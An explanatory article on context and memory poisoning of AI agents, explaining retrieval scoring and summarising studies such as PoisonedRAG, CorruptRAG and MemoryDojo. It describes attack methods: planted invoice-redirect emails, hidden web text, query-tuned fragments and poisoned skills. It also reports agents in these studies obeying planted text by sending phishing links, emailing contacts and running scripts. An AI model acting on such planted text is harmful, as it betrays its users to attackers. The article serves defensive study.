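# Context poisoning through retrieval cycles in AI agents

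## Agents that retrieve text and keep notes

Context poisoning means planting false or malicious text where an AI agent will take it into its context. The context is all the text that a language model receives when it produces its next output. An agent that searches, reads and keeps notes fills much of its context with material that neither its user nor its builder wrote. Any of that material the agent saves can re-enter its context during later work, long after the original web page or email is no longer there.

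A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it is given, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's numerical parameters, or weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), points out that a deployed model's parameters do not change by themselves with new interactions or feedback. So anything the model needs to know about a particular user or task must be in its context. The context typically begins with a system prompt containing the builder's standing instructions, followed by the user's request and whatever else the surrounding software adds. The model receives all of this as one run of text.

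An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions for reading email, searching the web, running code or changing a calendar. The model produces a tool call, the software runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues until it gives a final response. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre treats an agent's tools, external data sources and memory as separate places where vulnerabilities can enter.

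Agents have a memory because their context has a maximum length and usually starts fresh with each new task. In *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for poisoning through agent memory, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) write that long-running agents need somewhere to keep facts, preferences and experience because their context is limited. Some of their test runs begin with a history of about 48 earlier conversations and roughly 500 messages. An agent could not reread all of that before every task, and most of it would be irrelevant.

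The usual remedy is a store, which is a searchable collection of documents, saved notes or both. Each item in the store is a record, and each task that the agent carries out from a fresh context is a session. In the simplest arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model draws on a document collection that other people maintain. Chen and colleagues treat RAG with a static collection as a borderline case and focus on agents that write and revise their own stored state. This distinction matters for poisoning because a bad document in a static collection can mislead the model many times without multiplying, while an agent that takes notes can turn it into several bad records.

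### How retrieval picks the records

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, set out the standard procedure. An encoder, itself a trained model, converts each record into an embedding: a list of numbers that places the text in a space where texts of similar meaning tend to lie close together. The same encoder converts the query. A similarity function then scores the query against every record, and the k records with the highest scores go into the context. In symbols, for a query q and a collection D of N records,

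R(q, D) = Top-k of { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }, for i = 1, …, N,

where E is the encoder and σ the similarity function. A common choice for σ is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The dot product a · b multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. A cosine of 1 means the embeddings point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Some systems use the plain dot product instead.

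Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the working. Suppose a user asks an assistant where the March invoice should go, and the encoder turns that question into (0.8, 0.6). The store holds four records:

| Record | Embedding | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's billing office takes invoices by email | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| A false note about where the user wants invoices sent | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
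| Notes from the March budget meeting | (0, 2) | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| The kitchen closes early on Friday | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With cosine scoring and k = 2, the billing record and the false note enter the context. The score doesn't reflect that the note is false, because similarity measures what a text is about. With k = 1 the false note stays out, but only because the billing record matches better. The plain dot product ranks the meeting notes first because their embedding vector is longer, which moves the false note to third place. (Many systems scale all embeddings to length one, and then the two measures give the same ranking.) So whether a poisoned record reaches the model depends on its own wording, the other records, k and the scoring rule.

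Some memory systems can retrieve text by following links or searching a graph, as well as by ranking it by similarity. The five systems that Yang and colleagues compare include one that keeps linked notes, one that keeps a graph of entities and relations, and one that keeps short facts extracted from past sessions.

### The retrieval cycle and the invoice email

In an example from Yang and colleagues, an office assistant reads an email containing the false claim that its user wants outgoing invoices sent to a particular address, which is the attacker's. An assistant with a store might save the claim as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, whereas one without a store might leak one invoice and then start its next task without it.

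The notation in *MemoryDojo* makes the steps explicit. For session number t,

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ),

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ).

Here xₜ is the user's request, and Mₜ₋₁ is the store as the previous session left it, with M₀ empty. The retrieval procedure ρ (rho) takes the store and the request and returns the text cₜ. The software joins this text to the request before the model starts work, so cₜ is only the retrieved part of the context. The session τₜ (tau) consists of the request, each action the agent took, each tool result, and the final response. The update U takes the old store and the finished session and produces the new store. It covers whatever a given memory system does when it saves, such as extracting facts, merging entries, or linking notes. This saving is the agent's write-back, and one pass through retrieval, session, and update is a retrieval cycle.

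Suppose the email arrives in session 3, when the user asks for a summary of unread mail. The false preference is in one of the tool results, so it is part of τ₃, and the update M₃ = U(M₂, τ₃) may turn it into a record. Sessions 4 to 8 concern travel and meetings, and the record has no effect on them. In session 9 the user asks the assistant to send the March invoice. The record's subject matches the request, so c₉ = ρ(M₈, x₉) may well include it, and the assistant may act on it. If it does, τ₉ contains an invoice going to the attacker's address, and U can save that too.

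The attack can fail at any of those steps. U may discard the claim or make it useless by rewording it, ρ may not retrieve it, and the model may read it and still not do what the attacker wants. Even so, all five systems that Yang and colleagues tested were susceptible, though to very different degrees.

The notation simplifies by having the agent retrieve once before a session and write once after it, while many agents also search and save during a task. *MemoryDojo* also keeps cₜ out of the material that U processes, so that old records are not copied back wholesale. Retrieved text can then re-enter the store only through what the agent did or wrote under its influence. An agent that saves its full context can also copy retrieved text back directly.

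### Poisoning and its neighbours

Training-data poisoning also plants bad text, but in the data a model learns from. It changes the model's weights, so it affects everyone who uses the model. Tran and colleagues describe a related attack, TrojanRAG, which trains the retriever to fetch the attacker's text when a query contains a trigger. Context poisoning changes no weights and works through the text the model reads. In practice, the two are becoming more alike. Sotiropoulos (2026) observes in *Agentic Security* that the industry increasingly adapts agents by changing their memory instead of retraining the model, which exposes systems already in use to risks once confined to controlled training pipelines.

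Prompt injection places adversarial instructions in a model's input. It is direct when the attacker addresses the model as a user would, and indirect when the instructions sit in a document, message or web page that the model reads while working for somebody else. The Australian guidance gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Studies of indirect injection typically measure effects within one session, and the attack ends when that session's context is gone. Context poisoning, as discussed here, continues through the agent's store into later sessions that never touch the original email. Indirect injection is often how the poisoned record enters the store, but the record need not contain any instruction.

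Contamination can happen without an attacker. An agent may keep a supplier's address after the supplier has moved, or invent a detail in a summary and later retrieve that detail as fact. Chen and colleagues stress a less obvious case, in which legitimate stored material becomes unsafe because the agent reuses it for longer, or more widely, than its original conditions allowed. For example, if a user asks for one invoice to go to a private address, the assistant could save this as a standing preference. The damage might look the same as in the attack, but nobody designed the record to rank highly in retrieval or evade a check, so tests on accidental errors are weak evidence of how well a defence would work against an adversary.

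Context poisoning can plant instructions or false facts. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes both malicious instructions and false or misleading information in its entry on RAG poisoning. A planted instruction is meant to change what the agent is doing, while a false fact changes which action appears to complete the existing task correctly. The invoice email has features of both, since it reads as a statement about the user but works as an order for every invoice that follows. A check that looks for commands is more likely to catch an instruction than a plausible sentence about where somebody's invoices go.

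### The OWASP and MITRE entries

Two widely used security references list the threat. One is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025), a community organisation for software security, published in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. Its review board included people from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The sixth entry, ASI06, is Memory & Context Poisoning. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, describes it as adversaries poisoning RAG stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge, bias an agent's logic or trigger hidden behaviour across sessions or agents. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the ASI06 entry says the core problem is persistence, because the corrupted material stays available and keeps shaping what the agent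 does.

MITRE's ATLAS entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) covers manipulation of the context that an agent's language model uses, with the aim of persistently changing the agent's behaviour. It has two branches. *Memory* covers text that an attacker gets into the memory an assistant keeps between chats, by direct or indirect injection. *Thread* covers instructions that last for the rest of one conversation, which can be a long time now that models accept longer contexts. ATLAS has separate entries for poisoned document collections (AML.T0070) and for content planted where an agent's tools will fetch it (*AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*). OWASP's single entry covers most of these attacks, and "context poisoning" has that broader meaning here.

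A threat's place on either list reflects expert judgement that it is serious, not how often attacks occur. There is some evidence of use outside the laboratory, though. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports that businesses have hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. When a user clicks one, the instructions tell the user's assistant to remember the business as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft classes this under AML.T0080. As in the invoice email, the businesses try to plant a claim about whom to trust in the notes the assistant will consult later. Their motive is marketing, and the evidence concerns attempts more than successes.

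### What the attacker controls

The usual attacker in this literature controls some outside text and little else. In *MemoryDojo*, the attacker adds one passage to one tool result in one session, with at least one session still to come, and does nothing further. The attacker cannot control the system prompt, the user's requests, the memory system's code or any later tool results. Anyone who can email the office assistant's user has this much access.

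Some studies assume a more capable attacker. Tran and colleagues separate black-box attackers, who see only a system's behaviour, from white-box attackers, who know the internals of the retriever and can tune their text against it. MITRE also allows for an intruder who breaks into a database and adds records directly. Success rates that depend on white-box knowledge or database access are weak evidence of what someone who can only send an email could do.

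The limits on the attacker apply at the start of an attack and may not last. The OWASP article on memory describes research on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code by Cisco, where the article's author works. A user cloned a software repository, let the agent help and approved the installation of a dependency. The malicious payload then reached the agent's persistent memory and global configuration, and through them influenced the system prompt. The effects lasted across sessions, projects and reboots. This attacker could do more than one who can only write text in an email, because installing a package can run code. But this attacker also had no direct access to the system prompt, and influenced it because the software copied stored notes into it. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50.

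## How poisoned text gets retrieved

Planted text can do harm only if it ranks among the top k records for a query the agent issues and then changes the model's output. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

Write p for the planted text, D for the clean store and a for the output the attacker wants. With R(q, D) as the top-k retrieval defined earlier, the conditions are

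p ∈ R(q, D ∪ {p}),

LLM(q, R(q, D ∪ {p})) = a.

The symbol ∈ means "is one of", and D ∪ {p} is the store with the planted text added. The first condition holds if p scores higher than the k-th best clean record, which is the lowest-scoring one that would otherwise be retrieved.

Suppose the office assistant from the invoice example searches its store for where the March invoice should go, with k = 3.

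| Passage | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's billing office takes invoices by email | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| Contract clause on invoicing | 0.78 | 2 | 2 |
| Planted claim about where the user wants invoices sent | 0.76 | – | 3 |
| Notes on the February invoice | 0.71 | 3 | 4 |
| Notes from the March budget meeting | 0.55 | 4 | 5 |

The February notes ranked third with a score of 0.71, so the planted claim, which scores 0.76, displaces them. If the store had held one more clean passage scoring, say, 0.80, the third-best clean score would have been 0.78 and the planted claim would not have been retrieved. An attacker who can't see the store doesn't know what score the planted claim has to beat.

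The model now reads two correct passages and one false one, and it may well follow the correct ones. Suppose the assistant words this search in 100 different ways over time. The planted claim reaches the top three for 80 of them, and the assistant uses the attacker's address in 60 of those 80. Then

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(effect | retrieved) = 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60,

where the vertical bar means "given that". An experiment that put the claim into the context by hand would report 75%.

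The two conditions can also conflict. Zou and colleagues point out that a text identical to the question would rank very high but might not mislead the model. They therefore built each planted text from two parts, one to make it similar to the question and one to give the false answer, and required the combined text to meet both conditions.

### From five planted texts to one

*PoisonedRAG* (February 2024) attacked question answering over a fixed document collection. Zou and colleagues took 100 factual questions from each of three public datasets, whose collections hold 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts, and picked a wrong answer for each question. They then planted five texts per question, the same number the system retrieved at a time.

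The attack's headline success rate is 90%. Against Google's PaLM 2, with no access to the retriever, it produced the chosen wrong answer for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three datasets. Results were similar when the attacker knew the retriever's parameters (97%, 94% and 90%).

Some of the comparison attacks show what happens when one condition fails. On the Natural Questions dataset, planting only the question filled all five places but produced the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. Planting only the part with the false answer filled about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, that part alone filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time, so a false passage about the right subject can rank well without extra text to help it get retrieved.

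*PoisonedRAG* planted five texts for each question, and the retriever returned five. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved texts were planted. The model usually had little or no other text to read, so the generation condition was much easier to meet than in the invoice example.

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (April 2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues criticized attacks that plant five texts per question. Among 50 of the Natural Questions, they found that most had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five results, so five planted texts would outnumber the correct ones. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, adds one text per question and leaves the other four places to clean passages. Its two versions succeeded 84% to 98% of the time across three datasets and four OpenAI models. *PoisonedRAG* succeeded 52% to 83% of the time when they limited it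 to one text per question and gave it no access to the retriever.

Both attacks got their text into the top five almost every time, so the gap in their success rates arose after retrieval. CorruptRAG exploits language models' tendency to favour information that appears recent and casts doubt on the competing answer, which makes it harder for correct passages to outweigh the poisoned text. A defence that increases the number of correct passages cut *PoisonedRAG*'s success rate on Natural Questions from 69% to 14%, but cut that of one version of CorruptRAG only from 97% to 80%.

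Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the question, and CorruptRAG also requires the attacker to know the correct answer in advance. The question's exact wording seems to matter less, since rewording the questions before retrieval lowered the same version of CorruptRAG only to 91%. The tests cover short factual questions with one right answer, which are very different from an agent's decisions about what to do next.

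### Tests that skip retrieval

Much of the research on indirect prompt injection assumes that the malicious text is already in the context. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao et al., USENIX Security 2026) argues that this leaves out the hardest step. Some experiments put the text in the latest email and have the user ask about that email. Others build a collection that contains only the malicious text. Both designs measure P(effect | retrieved) but not P(retrieved).

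Chang and colleagues drew 100 queries from each of 11 standard search collections, which ranged from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each query, they planted one text and checked whether it reached the top five results. A plain malicious instruction never reached the top five in any collection. They then added a short fragment that software had tuned to the query using only the embedding model's outputs. With a fragment of five to ten tokens, the text reached the top five almost every time in seven of the collections. Harder collections, such as MS MARCO, needed around 15 tokens for the success rate to pass 80%. The tuning cost as little as $0.21 per query with a commercial embedding model.

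The attack's success depended on how well the clean documents matched the query, as in the invoice example, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best clean document had an average similarity of 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. A store with many good records on a subject is therefore harder to poison on that subject. Poisoned text would more easily outrank an agent's notes on a new supplier or an unusual request.

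The finding that untuned text was never retrieved may not apply to all poisoned text, because the test used a generic command unrelated to the queries. Even without tuning, a false statement about a query's subject is much closer to the query, as the HotpotQA result shows. Many of the poisoned records that matter to a note-taking agent are statements of this kind.

Chang and colleagues also attacked complete email agents, using the Enron corpus, a public archive of real company email. They generated ten common questions from one user's mail and planted one email for each question. They ran the experiments five times, with agents that used GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, both 2024 models. The last column of the table gives the range across two versions of the tuned attack.

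| Attacker's aim | Model | Text placed in context | Text had to be retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent give a chosen answer | GPT-4o | 4% | 2–16% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0–4% |
| Make it send a phishing link | GPT-4o | 77% | 66–84% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 64–74% |
| Make it pass the planted instructions on by email | GPT-4o | 1% | 0–18% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 46–64% |
| Make it email every contact | GPT-4o | 100% | 92–98% |
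| | GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 58–84% |
| Make a single agent run a malicious script | GPT-4o | 2% | 2–4% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 22–26% |
| Make a team of agents run a malicious script | GPT-4o | 58% | 72–80% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 36–42% |

Placing the text by hand overstated how often GPT-4o-mini would pass the instructions on and understated how often it would run the script when working alone. One possible reason for the low estimates is that text tuned to the query also looks more relevant to the model that reads it. Some gaps may be noise, though, since the 58% for the team of agents has a standard deviation of 18 points and the 72% beside it has one of 16.

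The top two rows also show that an attack can fail even when its text is retrieved. The tuned email reached the top five in nearly every run but hardly ever made the agent give the attacker's chosen answer. A similar instruction often worked in simpler tests where the model received the question and documents together and had no tools.

Agents often reword a question before searching, which also makes the retrieval condition harder to meet. In the phishing test with GPT-4o, a simpler attack built around the user's own wording reached the top five results only 56% of the time.

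Earlier success rates aren't all comparable, because some experiments placed the poisoned text by hand instead of having the system retrieve it. Those rates measure how a model behaves after retrieval, not how often a whole attack succeeds. *PoisonedRAG* and CorruptRAG both included retrieval, searching collections of millions of texts. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues reported a 97% success rate on Natural Questions with the model LLaMA-2-7B and five planted texts. When Chang and colleagues re-ran the method on the same model and dataset with one planted text, it succeeded 58% of the time.

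Chang and colleagues' near-perfect retrieval depends on knowing, or guessing well, which embedding model the target uses. A fragment tuned on one small open model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the target used OpenAI's embedding model. They also tested only retrieval by embedding similarity. Many products combine that with keyword search or use a second model to re-rank the results, so retrieval rates may differ there.

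### Where planted text comes in

Web pages are the most open channel because anyone can publish a page or forum post that a deep-research agent may read. Existing pages can be altered too. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint in which a travel assistant reads a page containing text hidden from human visitors. The assistant's browser tool extracts all the readable text, visible and hidden, and passes it on without the formatting, so the model can't tell which parts a person would have seen. The assistant saves the planted advice and later recommends the attacker's booking service.

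Forcepoint's list of sources also includes shared documents, PDFs with hidden text, support tickets, email footers and workplace chat messages. Forcepoint sells security products, and its list doesn't include how often each source leads to a successful attack. Anyone who knows the address can send an email, but adding text to a company's internal document collection normally requires an insider or a stolen account. An agent usually reads pages, files and mail through tools, so text from most of these sources arrives in tool results.

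When several people share one agent's store, a user with no special access can plant records in it through normal-looking queries, an attack called MINJA. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, cites a January 2026 paper which cautions that the reported success figures came from idealised conditions. An outsider can also use a prepared link to put text into the user's own input field, as the "Summarize with AI" buttons do, so that it arrives as if the user had typed it.

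Messages from other agents can carry poisoned text to an agent that never accessed the original source. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco warns that an agent may pass a poisoned memory to a subagent working in the background. Chang and colleagues' results give this concern some support, since GPT-4o ran the script far more often in a team of agents than alone. They suggest this may be because the agent running the code saw only some code from a teammate, not the planted email or the user's request.

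Links between records can let a planted note be retrieved even when its own similarity is too low. A note with a similarity of 0.40 would not be retrieved in the invoice table, but if the store links it to the contract clause, a system that follows links can retrieve both. The attacker then needs the link to exist and the clean record to rank well. The experiments by Zou, Zhang, Chang and their colleagues select records by similarity, so their rates don't cover attacks that use links.

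### How the text becomes a record

For an agent that takes notes, arriving in the context is only the start, because the text still has to get into the store. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four write channels by what sets off the saving and what decides the content:

- An outside text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as told.
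- The system prompt contains a standing policy to save useful information, and the model judges that the text qualifies.
- The context fills up or the session ends, and the software condenses the history into notes. This step is called compaction.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, or skill.

Only the first channel needs an explicit command to save. A plausible false statement can enter through the standing policy without one, because the model chooses what to save.

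Dash and colleagues trace these openings to nine weaknesses. Two are in the models, which don't reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of where a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which have a vague policy on saving and compaction instructions that don't account for sources. The other five are in the surrounding software, which, for example, typically saves records without checking them and lets outside text influence when compaction happens.

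They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 cases with the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each attack, they checked whether the planted instruction was in the agent's store. If it was, they started a new session with a related question and checked whether the response reflected the instruction. Multiplying the success rates of these two steps gives the share of all attempts that succeeded at both.

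| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | Effect if saved | Both | Hermes: saved | Effect if saved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Repetition that survives compaction | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
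| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Poisoned skill | – | – | – | 58% | 62% | 36% |

OpenClaw has no channel for saving skills, so the last attack doesn't apply to it.

Much of the difference between the agents comes from how they use their memory stores. Hermes copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned record there reaches the model without having to rank highly in a search. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Hermes also saves more freely and compacts sooner, after 2,200 characters. These behaviors are hard to give up because they also help an agent with long tasks.

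The plausible false fact was the least effective attack on OpenClaw, but it is harder to spot. PromptArmor, the most accurate of four prompt-injection detectors that Dash and colleagues tested, caught 84% of the attacks with explicit signs of manipulation and 42% of those without.

These rates come from a single model. In the email, chat and web tasks, the agent received the planted text in a block marked as untrusted, whereas a deployed agent would have fetched it with a tool. The marking may have made the agents more careful. But the follow-up question was always about the subject of the planted record, which favoured the attacker on OpenClaw.

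### Attempts outside the laboratory

Microsoft's February 2026 account of "Summarize with AI" buttons is the main field evidence for these attacks. Its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 distinct prompts written to make an assistant remember a company favourably. The prompts came from 31 companies, one of them a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The most aggressive were written to store complete marketing copy in the assistant's memory. Free tools generate such buttons, so a company needs no technical skill to try this.

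Microsoft didn't measure any effect. It gives no figures for how many users clicked, how many assistants saved the text or how many later recommendations changed. It says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Copilot. The article's example of an executive who commits millions to a poisoned recommendation is invented. The field evidence therefore doesn't test either condition.

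Microsoft calls the technique "already widespread". David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, was more cautious. He said in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, November 2026) that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations came from researchers. The two statements are compatible, because every case Microsoft found involved a real business promoting itself, and none involved a criminal group. However, Kasabji's remark is one practitioner's impression, and a victim may have nothing to report if the record was planted months earlier.

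## How poison persists and spreads from one cycle to the next

Poisoned text that an agent has read can return to its context through two loops. Within a task, a search result can shape the agent's working notes and its next searches, which can bring the text back until the task ends. Across sessions, the agent saves records to a store after one task and retrieves them in later ones, and this loop can continue for as long as the store exists.

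In the invoice example, the poison persists if the false preference from session 3 remains a single record but enters the context in sessions 9, 14 and 20. It propagates if the assistant follows that preference in session 9 and saves a note that the March invoice went to the attacker's address. The store then holds a second poisoned record, which the assistant wrote itself. This note doesn't mention the email, and deleting the original record would leave it in place.

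Accumulation is growth in the number of poisoned records. It can come from propagation or from an agent reading the same bad page many times and saving it each time. An attack can persist for months without adding records, so its persistence does not show that poisoned records are accumulating.

### The loop inside one task

Deep-research agents take a question, run many web searches and write a report with cited sources. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested how easily text on an edited page gets into such reports. They used three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o-mini. As it works, each system stores sources, interim findings and earlier searches in a knowledge base, which it draws on for the report.

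The systems word their searches differently from run to run, so an attacker can't predict the queries, but the results overlap heavily. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one video for 11 different product-comparison questions. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurant tips and cancelling a subscription, 17% to 23% of the retrieved URLs were on sites where users supply the content, such as Reddit and YouTube. An attacker who comments on a frequently retrieved page on one of these sites can reach many users without knowing what they asked.

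To avoid polluting the real web, Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results. Whenever a chosen page came up, their software added a passage promoting a fictional product or business. In one setting, the systems received only search snippets of about 25 words, and the software added about 13 words to the snippet of one page per topic. In the other, they received whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and the software added about 130 words to the end of each of three threads per topic.

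| System | Setting | Poisoned share of retrieved text | Runs that retrieved it | Reports that mention the fiction | Mention rate if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | Snippets | 0.1% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| | Full threads | 0.6% | 36% | 19% | 53% |
| STORM | Snippets | 0.6% | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| | Full threads | 0.5% | 76% | 31% | 41% |
| OmniThink | Snippets | 3.1% | 57% | 22% | 38% |
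| | Full threads | 3.9% | 62% | 18% | 30% |

The poisoned share is the median among runs that retrieved the passage. In Co-STORM and STORM it was well under 1%, yet about half of the exposed reports mentioned the fictional name, while none of the unexposed reports did.

The systems differ because each carries text forward in its own way. Co-STORM runs a conversation between several agents and adds a passage to its knowledge base once any agent cites it, which keeps the passage available for the final report. Co-STORM cited the planted text every time it retrieved it. OmniThink instead selects the three passages most similar to each section of its report, which often leaves the planted text out.

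After an early version of the study appeared, moderators of a supplements forum said they were already seeing this kind of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues then ran Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such forums. It retrieved the planted text for 99 of them and mentioned a nonexistent compound in 46 reports (10%).

These results show the planted text persisting within a task, from an early search to the finished report. The researchers didn't measure whether it changed what the systems searched for next, so the results cover only part of the loop. Every run also started fresh, and none of these systems saved its report to a store. An agent that did would carry the fictional product into later sessions.

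### Tracing one planted passage across sessions

*MemoryDojo* studies the second loop. Each of its 155 trajectories is a sequence of 3 to 60 tasks, and the agent carries out each task in a separate session, with one store shared across the sequence. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks come from one of four domains (office work, travel, banking or workplace chat). Another 31 mix the four domains, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after filling the store with earlier conversations. The attacker's one passage normally arrives in the first session.

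Yang and colleagues measure what happens to the passage at each stage:

- Insertion is the share of runs in which the store contains the passage, or a reworded or partial version of it, after the session that read it.
- Retrieval is the share of later sessions in which at least one poisoned record enters the context.
- Persistence and propagation describe where those retrieved records came from. A session counts towards persistence if it retrieves a record from the original write, and towards propagation if it retrieves a poisoned record that a later session created or altered. It can count towards both.
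- Later-task reach is the share of later sessions in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

A language model judges whether a record contains the poison. Later-task reach excludes the session in which the agent first read the passage, so it measures only effects that passed through memory.

Of the five memory systems, A-MEM stores linked notes, Graphiti stores a graph, and Mem0 stores extracted facts. Memora links extracted facts to the full episodes they came from. Letta has several tiers, including a small core block that goes into every context. The table gives the results for single-domain trajectories, using GPT-5.6 Luna and an unoptimised passage. The three middle columns break down the sessions that retrieved poison.

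| System | Insertion | Retrieval | Original records only | Later records only | Both | Later-task reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 60% | 8% | 32% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 62% | 7% | 31% | 20% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 77% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 78% | 1% | 21% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 82% | 5% | 13% | 8% |

Reach is the retrieval rate times the rate of effect once retrieved, as in the earlier invoice calculation. For A-MEM, it is 0.898 × 0.234 = 0.210. The rate of effect once retrieved is nearly the same in four of the systems, about 23%, so the differences in their reach come almost entirely from retrieval. Graphiti stored the passage in 98% of runs but returned it in only a third of later sessions. It keeps the whole episode but retrieves short facts drawn from it. In one run the researchers inspected, those facts left out the instruction.

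The averages don't show how the pattern of harm differed between A-MEM and Letta. With A-MEM, the attack succeeded at least once in 46% of runs and in 21% of later tasks. With Letta, it succeeded at least once in only 17% of runs but in 15% of later tasks, which suggests that once the agent started following the poisoned instruction, it did so nearly every time. Letta's core block is a likely reason, since an instruction stored there doesn't have to match the task to reach the agent.

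Poison propagated in all five systems. Between 18% and 40% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one record written or altered after the original insertion. But 92% to 99% of these sessions also retrieved an original record, so the agent would usually have seen the poison even without propagation. In these runs, poison reached agents mainly because the original records persisted.

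The figures count sessions rather than records, so they show that poison propagates but not how fast poisoned records accumulate. Poison could spread more than they indicate in an agent that saves its whole context, because the benchmark keeps retrieved text out of new writes. The figures could also be too high, because the judge counts a fragment of the passage as a match.

### Stronger text and fuller stores

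Yang and colleagues also used a language model to adapt the passage to each memory system. The adapted versions reached 44% of later tasks with A-MEM (up from 21%), 46% with Letta (from 15%), 30% with Memora (from 20%) and 21% with Mem0 (from 8%). With Graphiti, the rate rose only from 8% to 9%.

Most of the increase for Letta and A-MEM came after retrieval. Letta retrieved the poison in 72% of later sessions instead of 65%, while the chance that the agent then acted on it rose from 24% to 64%. The increase for Mem0 came partly from more of the text surviving the first write, where insertion rose from 61% to 77%.

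Propagation also became more common. Across the five systems, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved poison now retrieved some produced by later write-backs. The researchers suggest that an instruction repeated in several records can look like an established requirement. That is plausible, but the optimised text was also more persuasive in itself, and an agent that obeys more often leaves more records of having obeyed. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

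The attack weakened when the store already held about 50 harmless sessions. The next table compares the same mixed-domain tasks with and without that history. Its rates are lower than those above partly because most of the tasks are outside the domain the attacker targets.

| System | Retrieval, no history | Retrieval, with history | Reach, no history | Reach, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
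| A-MEM | 70% | 38% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 74% | 44% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Letta | 56% | 8% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38% | 19% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 13% | 5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Poison still entered the store about as often, but it was retrieved less often because more clean records were competing for the same places. The drop was largest for Letta. Yang and colleagues think that existing records influenced what Letta promoted to its core block, so the poison seldom got there. The low rates per task still add up over a long trajectory. With Memora, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs that began with a history.

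The effect of planting the optimised passage halfway through a single-domain trajectory varied more between memory systems. Reach fell from 46% to 7% with Letta and from 44% to 32% with A-MEM, but rose slightly with Mem0, from 21% to 25%.

In the mixed-domain runs, poison did propagate, but its spread didn't accelerate over time. With four of the systems, later-task reach was lower more than 30 sessions after insertion than in the first ten, and retrieval generally fell too. Letta stayed near 15% throughout. If poisoned records had been multiplying faster than clean ones, retrieval should have tended to rise.

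### A simple model of growth

A small calculation shows why propagation need not take over a store. It is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from an experiment. Suppose a store begins with 250 clean records and one poisoned record. Each session adds b clean records and, with probability r, c poisoned ones. After t sessions, the poisoned share is on average about

(1 + crt) / (251 + (b + cr)t).

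As t grows, the starting records matter less and less, and the share approaches

cr / (b + cr).

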